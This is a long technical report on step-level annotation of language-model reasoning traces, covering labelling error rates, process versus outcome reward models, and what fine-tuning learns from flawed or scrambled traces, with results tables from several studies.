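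Small error rates add up over a trace. If an annotator labels each step correctly 97% of the time, the chance of getting all ten steps of a trace right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. For 50 steps, it falls to about 22%. To get 90% of ten-step traces completely right, the annotator must label about 99% of steps correctly.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and they probably are not. The share of ten-step traces with every label right could range from 70%, if no trace has more than one wrong label, to 97%, if the wrong labels fill a few traces entirely. Mistakes probably cluster on hard problems, and they may also cluster by annotator, since Uesato and colleagues found that agreement rates were fairly bimodal, with most annotators in either a reliable or an unreliable group. If so, the true share is somewhat above 74%, but a developer cannot know by how much without relabelling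 whole traces.

The effect of a labelling error depends on how the labels are used. Fine-tuning usually uses whole traces, so a single missed error lets false text into the training data. For a PRM, each label is a separate example, so one wrong label need not spoil the others. But under the first-error scheme, one judgement determines many labels. Suppose a ten-step trace goes wrong at step 8 and the annotator marks step 3 by mistake. If the software then marks every later step incorrect, steps 3 to 7 all receive the wrong label. OpenAI's practice of stopping at the first error limits the damage to one wrong label, but the real error at step 8 goes unrecorded.

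### How accurate is PRM800K?

*VersaPRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for subjects beyond mathematics, gives the only accuracy figure in circulation for PRM800K's labels, an estimate of around 80%. This figure seems to refer to whole solutions rather than steps, because the paper gives it while discussing its own dataset, whose accuracy it measures by solution. A language model had labelled that dataset, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels.

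An accuracy figure of 80% is less alarming if it counts solutions whose labels are all correct, rather than individual labels. PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. Assuming mistakes are independent, 80% of solutions would have no labelling mistakes if each label were about 98% accurate. If each label were only 80% accurate, about 9% of solutions would have none.

The evidence for the figure is thin. *VersaPRM* supports it only with a link to a discussion on GitHub, where OpenAI published the dataset. For a proper estimate, qualified people would need to relabel a random sample without seeing the original ratings, then settle the differences. They would also need to report missed errors separately from false alarms and explain how they treated neutral ratings. Careful annotators may disagree over whether a step is neutral or positive, and counting those disagreements as errors would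 make the dataset look worse than it is.

### Carelessness, missing expertise and ambiguity

Labels can be wrong or disputed for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The simplest reason is carelessness, where an annotator who could have judged the step correctly skips a line or clicks the wrong button. Gold questions are good at catching carelessness because their answers are clear, but they are less good at measuring it. If an annotator gets 15 out of 20 right, their real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Developers have to combine results from several rounds to tell a poor annotator from an unlucky one.

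Gold questions also test annotators only on cases where the researchers are sure of the answer, so an annotator can do well on them and still be unreliable on subtle steps. OpenAI allowed for some uncertainty by having researchers mark which steps it would be reasonable to reject.

A lack of expertise is harder to fix. An annotator who doesn't know when a theorem applies will accept a misuse of it however carefully they read, and adding more annotators with the same gap makes the wrong label look more reliable. This probably explains the ProcessBench solutions in which several experts missed an error. The remedy is to hire people who know the subject or to give annotators a reference solution, as Zheng and colleagues did when theirs hesitated.

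Labels are also easier to trust if annotators can say when they don't know. PRM800K's annotators could flag a step they were unable to judge, but according to OpenAI they rarely did. It is impossible to tell from the data whether they were usually confident or were guessing.

Two careful experts would still disagree about some steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) separate several standards that people apply to a step, including validity, which means that the step contains no error, and coherence, which means that earlier steps have supplied what it needs. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem opens with "24 − 5 = 19". The line is valid because the box does hold 24 pencils, but it is not coherent because the reader hasn't been told where 24 comes from. Whether an annotator accepts it therefore depends on which standard they apply.

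Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other standards. Their example is the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators of one dataset treated as a necessary step and annotators of another treated as unnecessary. The two groups disagreed because they had different views of how much a reader needs spelled out, rather than because either was careless or ignorant.

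Uesato and colleagues report a similar case, in which a model had to work out how much change Carl gets from $10 after buying 60 cookies at $0.10 each. The model correctly wrote that he spent $6, but the accompanying calculator expression gave the price as 0.1000000000000002. An annotator marked the step incorrect. A strict reader would agree with that label, but a teacher might not mention the error.

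When a disagreement like this keeps coming up, the best remedy is a clearer rule. An instruction about rounding would settle the case of Carl's change, and one about empty lines would have kept an annotator from rejecting the fish solution over a blank line. Rules about steps won't help when the problem itself is ambiguous. Uesato and colleagues dropped problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous.

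Developers can find the cause of a disagreement by having the annotators review the disputed step again. If an annotator corrects the label on a second look, the mistake was probably careless. If they change it only after seeing a reference solution, they lacked knowledge. If both annotators have reviewed the step and the reference solution and still disagree, the labeling rule is probably unclear.

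### Voting or discussion

Cases that no rule covers need adjudication, in which someone weighs the arguments and decides. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labelling errors in existing datasets, shows how much discussion can reduce disagreement. Two experts labelled each example separately, without seeing the original label or a model's prediction, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that people may really read the few remaining examples differently.

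In 69.3% of the changes, the label went from 1 to 0, which in this study meant that the experts now recognised a contradiction. The researchers conclude that contradictions can be hard to find and that not every annotator notices them at first.

The pattern is a reason to worry about settling disputes by voting, although the study did not look at steps in mathematical solutions. If only one of four annotators spots a subtle gap in a proof, a vote records the proof as correct, whereas in a discussion that annotator can point to the gap and the others can check it. But a confident or senior person may win an argument without being right. Uesato and colleagues used adjudication where accuracy mattered most. They settled disagreements in their validation set themselves, which was feasible because it contained only 162 solutions.

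### Help from language models

Careful annotation takes 16 minutes a step, so letting a language model do some of the reading could save time. Pandit and colleagues allowed their annotators to use language models, the internet and mathematical software, but "strictly as assistive aids". The main risk of using a language model is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An annotator who reads a model's verdict before studying the step may look for reasons to agree with it.

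*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who were shown a language model's suggestions while labelling text. The task was subjective and deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, leaving open whether experts would overrule the model more readily. Most steps in a mathematical solution are either right or wrong, so annotators should have a clearer basis for disagreeing with the model. But people probably consult a model most when they are unsure, as the ProcessBench experts were on Olympiad problems, and they are then least able to check its advice.

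Anchoring would also bias labels toward accepting incorrect steps. When Pandit and colleagues tested language models on the finished Hard2Verify labels, the weaker ones accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 14% of the incorrect ones, so an annotator who trusted it would let many errors through. GPT-5 did far better, accepting 94% of the correct steps and rejecting 79% of the incorrect ones. A newer model may miss fewer errors, but annotators would also find a more convincing model harder to overrule.

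Model assistance can also make a benchmark's results circular. If annotators rely on a model, their labels will move towards its judgements, and that model will then score well against those labels.

The order of work can reduce these problems. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to classify speakers' attributes from text in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own initial judgement. An expert then reviewed disagreements and decided the final label. The model sometimes caught examples that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, and the researchers concluded that models can be useful as a check for overlooked cases. They chose this order because earlier work had warned of anchoring, but did not compare it with showing the model's output first.

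The same procedure would suit step labels. After accepting a step, an annotator would see any objection from the model and could recheck the line in question. This would help catch missed errors, which seem to be the mistakes people are most likely to make, while keeping the annotator's first judgement independent of the model.

Comparing annotators' labels with a model's does not catch mistakes that both make, because nobody reviews the steps on which they agree. Suppose annotators miss 10% of errors and the model misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2% of errors. If the model misses every error that the annotators miss, all 10% go undetected, the same as without the model. Developers can estimate the overlap by having experts relabel a random sample of the steps on which both agreed. They can also measure anchoring by attaching a wrong suggestion to some of the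 gold questions and counting how many annotators follow it.

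## Do fine-tuning and reward models use the same annotated traces?

One annotated trace can supply training examples for both SFT and a PRM, but they need different parts of it. The two founding studies used separate sets of traces for SFT and PRM training. The greatest-common-factor record, in which a false factorisation at step 3 leads to the answer 320,000, illustrates why.

### What SFT can use

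SFT raises the probability of whatever text a developer supplies. For a problem *q* and a target text made of tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁).

Here π is the policy, and π(*o*ₜ | …) is the probability it gives to token *o*ₜ after the problem and all earlier tokens of the target. The symbol Σₜ means a sum over every token, and developers then average over all the examples. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so training has the most effect on text the policy was unlikely to write.

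The formula does not depend on whether the text is true. If a developer trained on all 16 steps of the record, the policy would become more likely to write, incorrectly, that 200,000 is 2⁹ × 5⁴, so the developer has to cut the trace or repair it.

Cutting it leaves steps 1 and 2, which restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers. These steps are correct but contain no mathematics that the policy lacks. A developer could make them more useful by having the policy continue from step 2 many times and keeping the continuations that reach 40,000. This requires no further human effort, but nobody has checked the new steps.

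Repairing the trace takes three changes. Step 3 should give 200,000 as 2⁶ × 5⁵, step 15 should give the lowest powers as 6 and 4, and step 16 should multiply 64 by 625 to get 40,000. The eleven steps in between can stay as they are, so the repaired trace is complete, correct and mostly in the model's own words. The record contains no human correction because OpenAI had stopped collecting corrections by then. DeepMind had also given up on them.

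A developer can also exclude some tokens from the loss. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) masked the instructions and the user's question so that only the response tokens counted. The same technique could mask a bad step. The false factorisation would stay in the text as context, and the policy would train only on a new line after it that identifies and corrects the mistake. The policy could then learn to recover from an error without learning to make it, but somebody would still have to write the new line.

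### What a PRM can use

A PRM can learn from every rating in the record, including the negative ones. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, a method for labelling steps automatically, give the usual loss for training one, called cross-entropy:

PRM loss = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)], where *p*ᵢ = σ(*r*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ)).

The steps are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and *y*ᵢ is the label of step *i*, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The PRM computes a raw score *r* from the problem and the steps so far, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into *p*ᵢ, the probability that the step is good. Only one of the two terms in the brackets counts for each step, and the loss is small when *p*ᵢ is close to *y*ᵢ.

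Suppose a developer counts neutral ratings as good, so the three labels in the record are 1, 1 and 0. An untrained PRM gives the steps 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The loss is 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.92, about 1.07, and most of it comes from the third step, the false factorisation. If training lowers the third score to 0.10, the total falls to about 0.26. Steps 4 to 16 have no labels, so they add nothing to the loss.

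Each of the four alternatives to step 3 forms a separate example with the same two opening steps, so the record yields seven examples. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict all three ratings and decided how to treat neutral steps only when scoring. They tried counting neutral steps as good or as bad, and combining step scores by product or by minimum. The results of all four versions were within one percentage point of each other.

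Under DeepMind's scheme, the same trace would give sixteen examples, with steps 1 and 2 labelled 1 and all the others labelled 0. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for generating PRM data that follows the same rule. The method inserts an error into a trace, recomputes the later steps so that they follow from it, and labels the altered step and everything after it as negative. It replaces cross-entropy with a ranking loss, which trains the PRM to score valid steps higher than invalid ones.

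A PRM can be trained with the SFT loss by masking everything except the rating tokens. Lightman and colleagues did this by having the PRM output its rating as a single token after each step, which let them use ordinary language-model software. SFT trains the policy to reproduce the steps, so a false step harms it. But a PRM only takes the steps as input, and a false step with the right label gives it a useful example of an error.

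Each trace provides few rating tokens to train on, however. Uesato and colleagues' ORM predicts one token per reasoning step, while SFT has hundreds of target tokens per solution. The ORM needed about 20 times as many training steps as SFT, and they suspected that having so few targets was part of the reason.

### Training a policy on good and bad steps

Other methods let a policy learn directly from bad steps. Lambert describes preference training as contrastive, meaning the loss comes from comparing responses, so the policy also learns which ones to avoid. To train on individual steps this way, a developer needs a good step and a bad step that continue the same opening.

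The record contains three acceptable alternatives to step 3 and two bad ones (counting the original), which makes six possible pairs. In one of them, the good step is a proposal to use a factor tree for 200,000, and the bad step is the false factorisation. To train on such a pair, a developer compares the policy π with a frozen copy of it, π₀, made before training. For a step *s* that follows an opening *c*, let

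*d*(*s*) = log [π(*s* | *c*) / π₀(*s* | *c*)].

The value *d* is positive if training has made the step more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses the loss −log σ(β[*d*(good) − *d*(bad)]), where the constant β controls how strongly the policy responds to a difference. The loss falls as the good step gains probability relative to the bad one.

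These pairs would not be very good training data, because all three acceptable alternatives are rated neutral and none factors 200,000. The policy would learn to prefer a line that makes no progress to a failed attempt, and with enough such pairs it might learn to put off the hard part. Pairs with a positive step would be better, but a developer would have to find one. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *STEP-KTO*, faced this problem when they tested Step-DPO, which applies DPO to steps. They had a 70-billion-parameter model find the errors, sampled replacements, and dropped any problem still unsolved after eight attempts.

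Their own method uses each labelled step by itself instead of in pairs, so a record that ends at its first error is usable without any alternatives. The loss is λ(1 − σ(β[*d* − *z*])) for a good step and λ(1 − σ(β[*z* − *d*])) for a bad one, where λ sets how much good or bad steps count and *z* measures how far the policy has drifted from the frozen copy overall. With λ and β at 1 and *z* at 0, a step whose probability has not changed has a loss of 0.5. If training doubles the step's probability, the loss falls to 0.33 for a good step and rises to 0.67 for a bad one.

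### What DeepMind trained on

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned their policy on human-written GSM8K solutions, one for each of 7,118 training problems. They trained their PRM on human judgements of 1,560 solutions written by the fine-tuned model. Both sets cover GSM8K problems, but they share no traces.

Using the same traces for both would have been hard. The solutions supplied with GSM8K are meant to be correct, so nearly every step would have had the same label, and a PRM trained on them would have learned little about errors. Most of the errors a PRM needs to detect are the policy's own, and the policy has to be trained before anyone can annotate its solutions.

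The study compared many combinations of policies and reward models, all built on one model with 70 billion parameters. Some policies started from a version fine-tuned on the human-written solutions (SFT). Others started "few-shot", with five worked examples in the prompt and no training on human-written steps. The few-shot policies made it possible to test outcome supervision almost by itself.

Some policies then went through up to five rounds of expert iteration, the form of RL that fine-tunes a policy on a selection of its own traces. The researchers tried three ways of selecting:

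- **Final-answer RL** generated 96 solutions per problem and kept those with the correct answer. For policies that started from SFT, it kept one correct solution per problem.
- **ORM-RL** generated 96 solutions and kept the one that the ORM scored highest.
- **PRM-RL** generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the PRM scored highest, and continued from there until it reached an answer or 15 steps.

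In PRM-RL, human step labels did influence the policy, but only through the PRM's choices. The policy never trained on the annotated traces themselves.

Each system generated 96 solutions to each test problem. Systems without a reward model chose the most common answer. Systems with one chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score, and returned the highest-scoring of those solutions. The table gives both error rates as percentages. The low end of each range counts an error only when both annotators found one, and the high end counts it when either did.

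| Policy | Reward model used to choose | Trace error rate (range) | Final-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | None | Not measured | 41.5 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | None | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| SFT + final-answer RL | None | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| SFT | None | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Few-shot | ORM | Not measured | 27.8 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
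| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| SFT | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| SFT | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Outcome supervision produced almost as many correct final answers as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written solutions. The few-shot policy with final-answer RL had an error rate of 23.5%, against 22.3% for SFT, but it needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem, while SFT needed hundreds. Its reasoning was worse, with a higher trace error rate. Adding final-answer RL to the SFT policy produced more correct answers but did not improve the traces.

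Choosing solutions with a reward model reduced both trace error and final-answer error, and the type of reward model made little difference. For the SFT policy, the PRM did slightly better than the ORM on both measures. Its trace error was 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for the ORM, a difference of about two solutions among the 200 correct-answer solutions that annotators judged per system. The difference in final answers was about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

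The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of label type. Because there were only 1,560 human-labelled solutions, the researchers started from the ORM instead of training the PRM from scratch. The ORM had already learned from 96 solutions per problem, more than 680,000 in all. The comparison therefore measures how much a small set of human labels adds to a large set of automatic ones, and here it added little. A cheaper substitute for human judgement, which labelled steps by matching their intermediate results against other solutions, gave a final-answer error rate of 15.9%, slightly worse than the ORM alone.

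The reinforcement-learning results are similar. ORM-RL and PRM-RL performed almost equally well when the systems chose among 96 solutions. When the policy generated one solution, taking the most probable token at each step, the final-answer error rate was 41.1% after SFT, 35.0% after adding final-answer RL, 34.4% after PRM-RL and 31.2% after ORM-RL. All the RL results probably overstate performance slightly, because the researchers picked the best of the five rounds by its error rate on the test problems.

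One reason PRM-RL did no better may be its step-by-step search. When the researchers used the same kind of search on test problems, it raised the final-answer error rate by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and 3 with the ORM. In many of the failures, all 96 candidates for a step were invalid, often containing the same mistake, so the reward model had no valid step to select.

On the researchers' validation set, the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

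Part of this gap is expected. In the greatest-common-factor trace, the outcome label for steps 1 and 2 is "incorrect" because the answer is wrong, and no reward model could predict that from two sound opening steps. But the result also held when the researchers considered only the last step of each solution. At that step, the two labels differ only if a flawed trace reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for an ORM to learn to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer.

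This would explain how the few-shot policy with ORM-RL reached a trace error rate of 5.5% although nobody had labeled steps for it. If an ORM already approximates step labels on school mathematics, human step labels add little there. They can add more on harder problems, where Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for the PRM.

The PRM's scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the SFT system with the PRM declined the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

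### What OpenAI trained on

Lightman and colleagues used three separate sets of solutions. To fine-tune the model that wrote the solutions, they sampled solutions to the MATH training problems, kept those with the correct final answer, and trained the model on them once. They say this was meant only to teach the model the line-by-line format, not new skills. Human annotators could not have contributed to this step, because the solutions they labeled came from the resulting model.

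The researchers trained the PRM on PRM800K and the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that did not overlap with PRM800K. They could have trained the ORM on the PRM800K solutions, but expected a problem because most of those have wrong answers. Adding random solutions to the PRM800K ones did not improve the ORM.

In both studies, SFT came before annotation and PRM training came after it. A developer could use one set of labelled traces for both, but neither group did.

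### Why the two uses favour different traces

Annotators' time is limited, so researchers have to choose which traces to show them. OpenAI chose convincing solutions with wrong answers to suit the PRM. It estimated from smaller experiments that this made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. DeepMind used a simpler rule and took three solutions for each problem on which the SFT model's most common answer was wrong. This focused annotation on hard problems but still included some correct solutions.

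SFT, by contrast, needs complete solutions without mistakes. Over both phases of PRM800K, 73.1% of the rated steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. If that share holds for the 75,000 solutions OpenAI trained on, about 10,700 are usable whole. That is more than the 7,118 solutions DeepMind fine-tuned on, but collecting them this way is expensive, because annotators in the main phase worked through between seven and eight solutions for each one that ended correctly.

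These solutions are also an odd sample, since the selection rule was supposed to exclude correct answers. Those in the main phase are there because the researchers added them by hand or the automatic grader misjudged them. They average less than one per problem. A developer who needs only correct answers can get far more by sampling solutions and checking them with a program.

The many correct steps do not make up for this, because most of them come from solutions that go wrong later. A policy trained only on these steps would be trained mostly on the early parts of solutions, with few examples of how to finish one.

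Solutions with the right answer would serve both purposes. If an annotator finds one sound, it can go into the SFT data, and if the annotator finds a flaw, as in the face-mask problem, it is a valuable example for the PRM because an answer check would have passed it. OpenAI's rule selected solutions by their final answer, which mostly kept those with the right answer away from annotators.

Annotating right-answer solutions instead has drawbacks. If one in ten is flawed, an annotator has to read ten to find one error, whereas every wrong-answer solution contains at least one. DeepMind's annotators also agreed least about the right-answer solutions. A developer who wants both kinds of data may therefore do better to draw two samples, one of right-answer solutions for SFT and one of convincing wrong-answer solutions for the PRM.

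The conflict is mainly with SFT. Preference training and STEP-KTO also use bad steps, so a dataset full of errors suits them much better than it suits SFT, as long as it contains enough good steps to contrast with the bad ones.

### Pipelines that reuse the data

Several later projects did train a policy and a reward model on the same material. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to reusing human labels. To test whether human help on easy problems could improve results on hard ones, they fine-tuned policies on PRM800K solutions with correct answers and trained reward models on the human step labels.

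PRM800K did poorly as SFT data. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it solved 20.6% of a 500-problem MATH test with one answer per problem, compared with 31.4% for the same model fine-tuned on MetaMATH, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT. For a 34-billion-parameter model, the figures were 25.6% and 35.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to text quality, since PRM800K's solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained as a chatbot. They suggest that such data may teach a policy only the format of the task. But the two sets differ in other ways, such as MetaMATH's inclusion of GSM8K problems, so text quality may not explain the whole gap.

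The gap also depends on how many solutions the policy writes for each problem. When the larger model wrote 256 and took the most common answer, it scored 46.4% after training on PRM800K and 45.6% after training on MetaMATH. The PRM800K policy could evidently solve as many problems, but less reliably on a single try.

PRM800K was more useful as reward-model data. The larger policy, trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0% by majority vote over 256 solutions. The best system with a reward model, also trained on easy problems, reached 52.5% by choosing among 1,024 solutions, although some of that gain may come from the larger number of solutions. The best reward model on PRM800K was trained on both step labels and final-answer labels. This fits the makeup of the dataset, which marks the location of many errors but has few finished, correct solutions.

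SPARE uses one set of step labels for both fine-tuning and a process reward model (PRM), but a language model produced the labels. Rizvi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 20 solutions per problem, then prompted the same pretrained model to compare each step with a reference solution and mark it correct or incorrect. They used the labels to train a PRM and to choose pairs of solutions for preference training. In each pair, the preferred solution had the right answer and a higher average step score, and the rejected one had a wrong answer.

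The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned models when they wrote one answer per question. MuSiQue-Ans questions require several facts, and SpaRP-S tests spatial reasoning.

| Dataset | Second round of SFT | Pairs chosen by answer | Pairs chosen by answer and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.4 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| MuSiQue-Ans | 26.3 | 38.2 | 38.9 |
| SpaRP-S | 39.9 | 39.2 | 40.1 |

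Step labels improved results by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points over using the answers alone. The PRM's advantage over an ORM was similar on three of the datasets, at 0.5 points or less when each was used in its best way, but it was 2 points on SpaRP-S. These improvements are small, though Rizvi and colleagues report that they are statistically significant.

The fine-tuning results may understate how useful step labels are, because averaging the labels discards the position of each error. A ten-step solution with one false step and the right answer can still be preferred, and the policy then learns the false step along with the rest. Even in this pipeline, fine-tuning and the PRM used different examples. The researchers balanced positive and negative examples for the PRM, and needed a right and a wrong solution to the same problem for each preference pair.

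STEP-KTO uses no trained PRM. Lin and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge each step, and trained the policy directly on those judgments and a check of the final answer. In each round, the policy wrote eight solutions per problem, and the researchers skipped problems where all eight were right. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter policy solved 63.2% of the 500 MATH problems, up from 53.4%. The same method without step labels reached 60.6%, and SFT on correct-answer solutions reached 53.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, step labels added 0.6 points after one round.

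They also measured how often a correct answer came with a flawed step, using another language model as the judge. The share fell from 27.3% to 19.9% with step labels and to 21.1% without them. If these figures refer to the same solutions as the accuracy scores, they come to about 63 and 64 flawed solutions, respectively. The step labels would then have produced more correct answers but about the same number with flawed steps.

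More recent pipelines tend to share traces without collecting step labels. Yang and colleagues describe PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts, and RL Tango, which trains a policy and a step-checking model together using only outcome rewards. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses a PRM to locate the wrong steps in a policy's attempts and builds new training signals for the policy from them. Any human labels used to train such a PRM affect the policy indirectly, as they did in DeepMind's PRM-RL.

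Researchers have also used human step labels to fine-tune models that reason about a step before judging it. Rizvi and colleagues describe two such projects, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, in which a strong language model wrote explanations of whether each step in a solution was correct. The researchers kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K, and trained their models on them. Solutions full of errors can still be used, because the model learns to imitate the explanations rather than the solutions.

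## Does fine-tuning need traces whose every step has been checked?

Developers who fine-tune on model-written traces usually keep those with the right final answer without reading the steps. This filter takes very little work, but it lets through solutions like the one about the face masks. How much that matters depends on how common such solutions are and what a model learns from them.

### Errors behind right answers

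For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had experts read 1,700 solutions with correct final answers. The share with at least one wrong step rose steeply with problem difficulty.

| Source of the problem | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

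The same pattern held for every model that wrote solutions, and none did much worse than the others. At these rates, 10,000 solutions with right answers would include about 350 flawed ones if the problems were like GSM8K's, and about 5,200 if they were like Omni-MATH's. The rates exclude solutions on which the experts could not agree, and this exclusion could have raised or lowered them.

The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024 or earlier. More recent models also reach right answers through wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and asked for solutions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step.

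This is lower than the rates for Olympiad problems in ProcessBench, but the two aren't directly comparable. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification if it affects whether the solution is valid. Their figure is also uncertain. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. The two sets of labels agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label, and 16 of the 24 hidden errors depend on his decisions.

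The answer key can be wrong too. When Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the exam's questions, they found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Checking solutions against such a key means discarding some good ones and keeping some bad ones.

Language models can count hidden errors more cheaply, but not yet very accurately. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a model judge flagged at least one step in 5.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 1.0% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. In a separate check of 15 such flags, experts confirmed only 7. The judge and an arithmetic checker together found only 36% of the flawed steps in correct answers. Given both the unconfirmed flags and the missed errors, the true rates could be higher or lower.

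A solution can also be a poor example without containing a false step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for solutions that reach the answer by guessing, search or recall when the problem calls for a derivation. These made up an estimated 8.2% of the answers marked correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but that is debatable, because a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer. An annotator checking each step would find nothing to reject, so a developer who doesn't want a model to imitate such solutions needs a separate rule about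 method.

Ren and colleagues' claim that their rates are lower bounds is doubtful. Their panel of model judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they appeared in more than about 30% of solutions. If the true share were 10%, the panel would flag about 21%.

### Training on wrong and scrambled traces

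Several experiments suggest that models can learn a lot from bad traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, began with 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, reached the right answer. They damaged the traces in different ways and fine-tuned a copy of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. They fine-tuned another copy on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The table shows each copy's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

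| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Right answers, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, written solution kept | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace, meaning the order of its attempts, checks and backtracking, matters much more than the content of its steps. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning, whereas training on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points.

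However, fine-tuning on good traces gained only 9.6 points, so training on traces with wrong answers lost a third of that gain. On the hardest test, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the model solved 12 after training on traces with right answers and 9 after training on traces with wrong ones. A difference of three problems is too small to measure the loss precisely, but it doesn't show that the loss is negligible.

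The results for replaced digits are also weaker evidence about real mistakes than they seem. If random digits from 0 to 9 replace 70% of the originals, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because some replacements happen to match. Each of the other nine digits appears only 7% of the time, so a model that writes the most probable digit could still learn the right one. If every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and there is nothing to learn, which may be why accuracy collapsed between 70% and 100%. Real errors are not random in this way. If a model often makes the same mistake, such as double-counting in a certain type of problem, its traces will repeat it and fine-tuning will reinforce it.

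Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested more realistic errors. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write many solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on the right-answer traces, the wrong-answer traces, or the human-written solutions that came with the problems. In other experiments, they prompted the Gemma model to write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces. The table shows the results for a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems.

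| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17 |
| Right answers | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 19 |
| Right answers, with 25% thoroughly flawed | 18 |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14 |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12 |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model solved 12% of the problems with no examples in its prompt and 17% with four. Training only on thoroughly flawed traces therefore made it worse. The ordinary wrong-answer traces did much less damage, probably because they contained many correct steps. The researchers read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. Of ten right-answer traces, four were fundamentally flawed.

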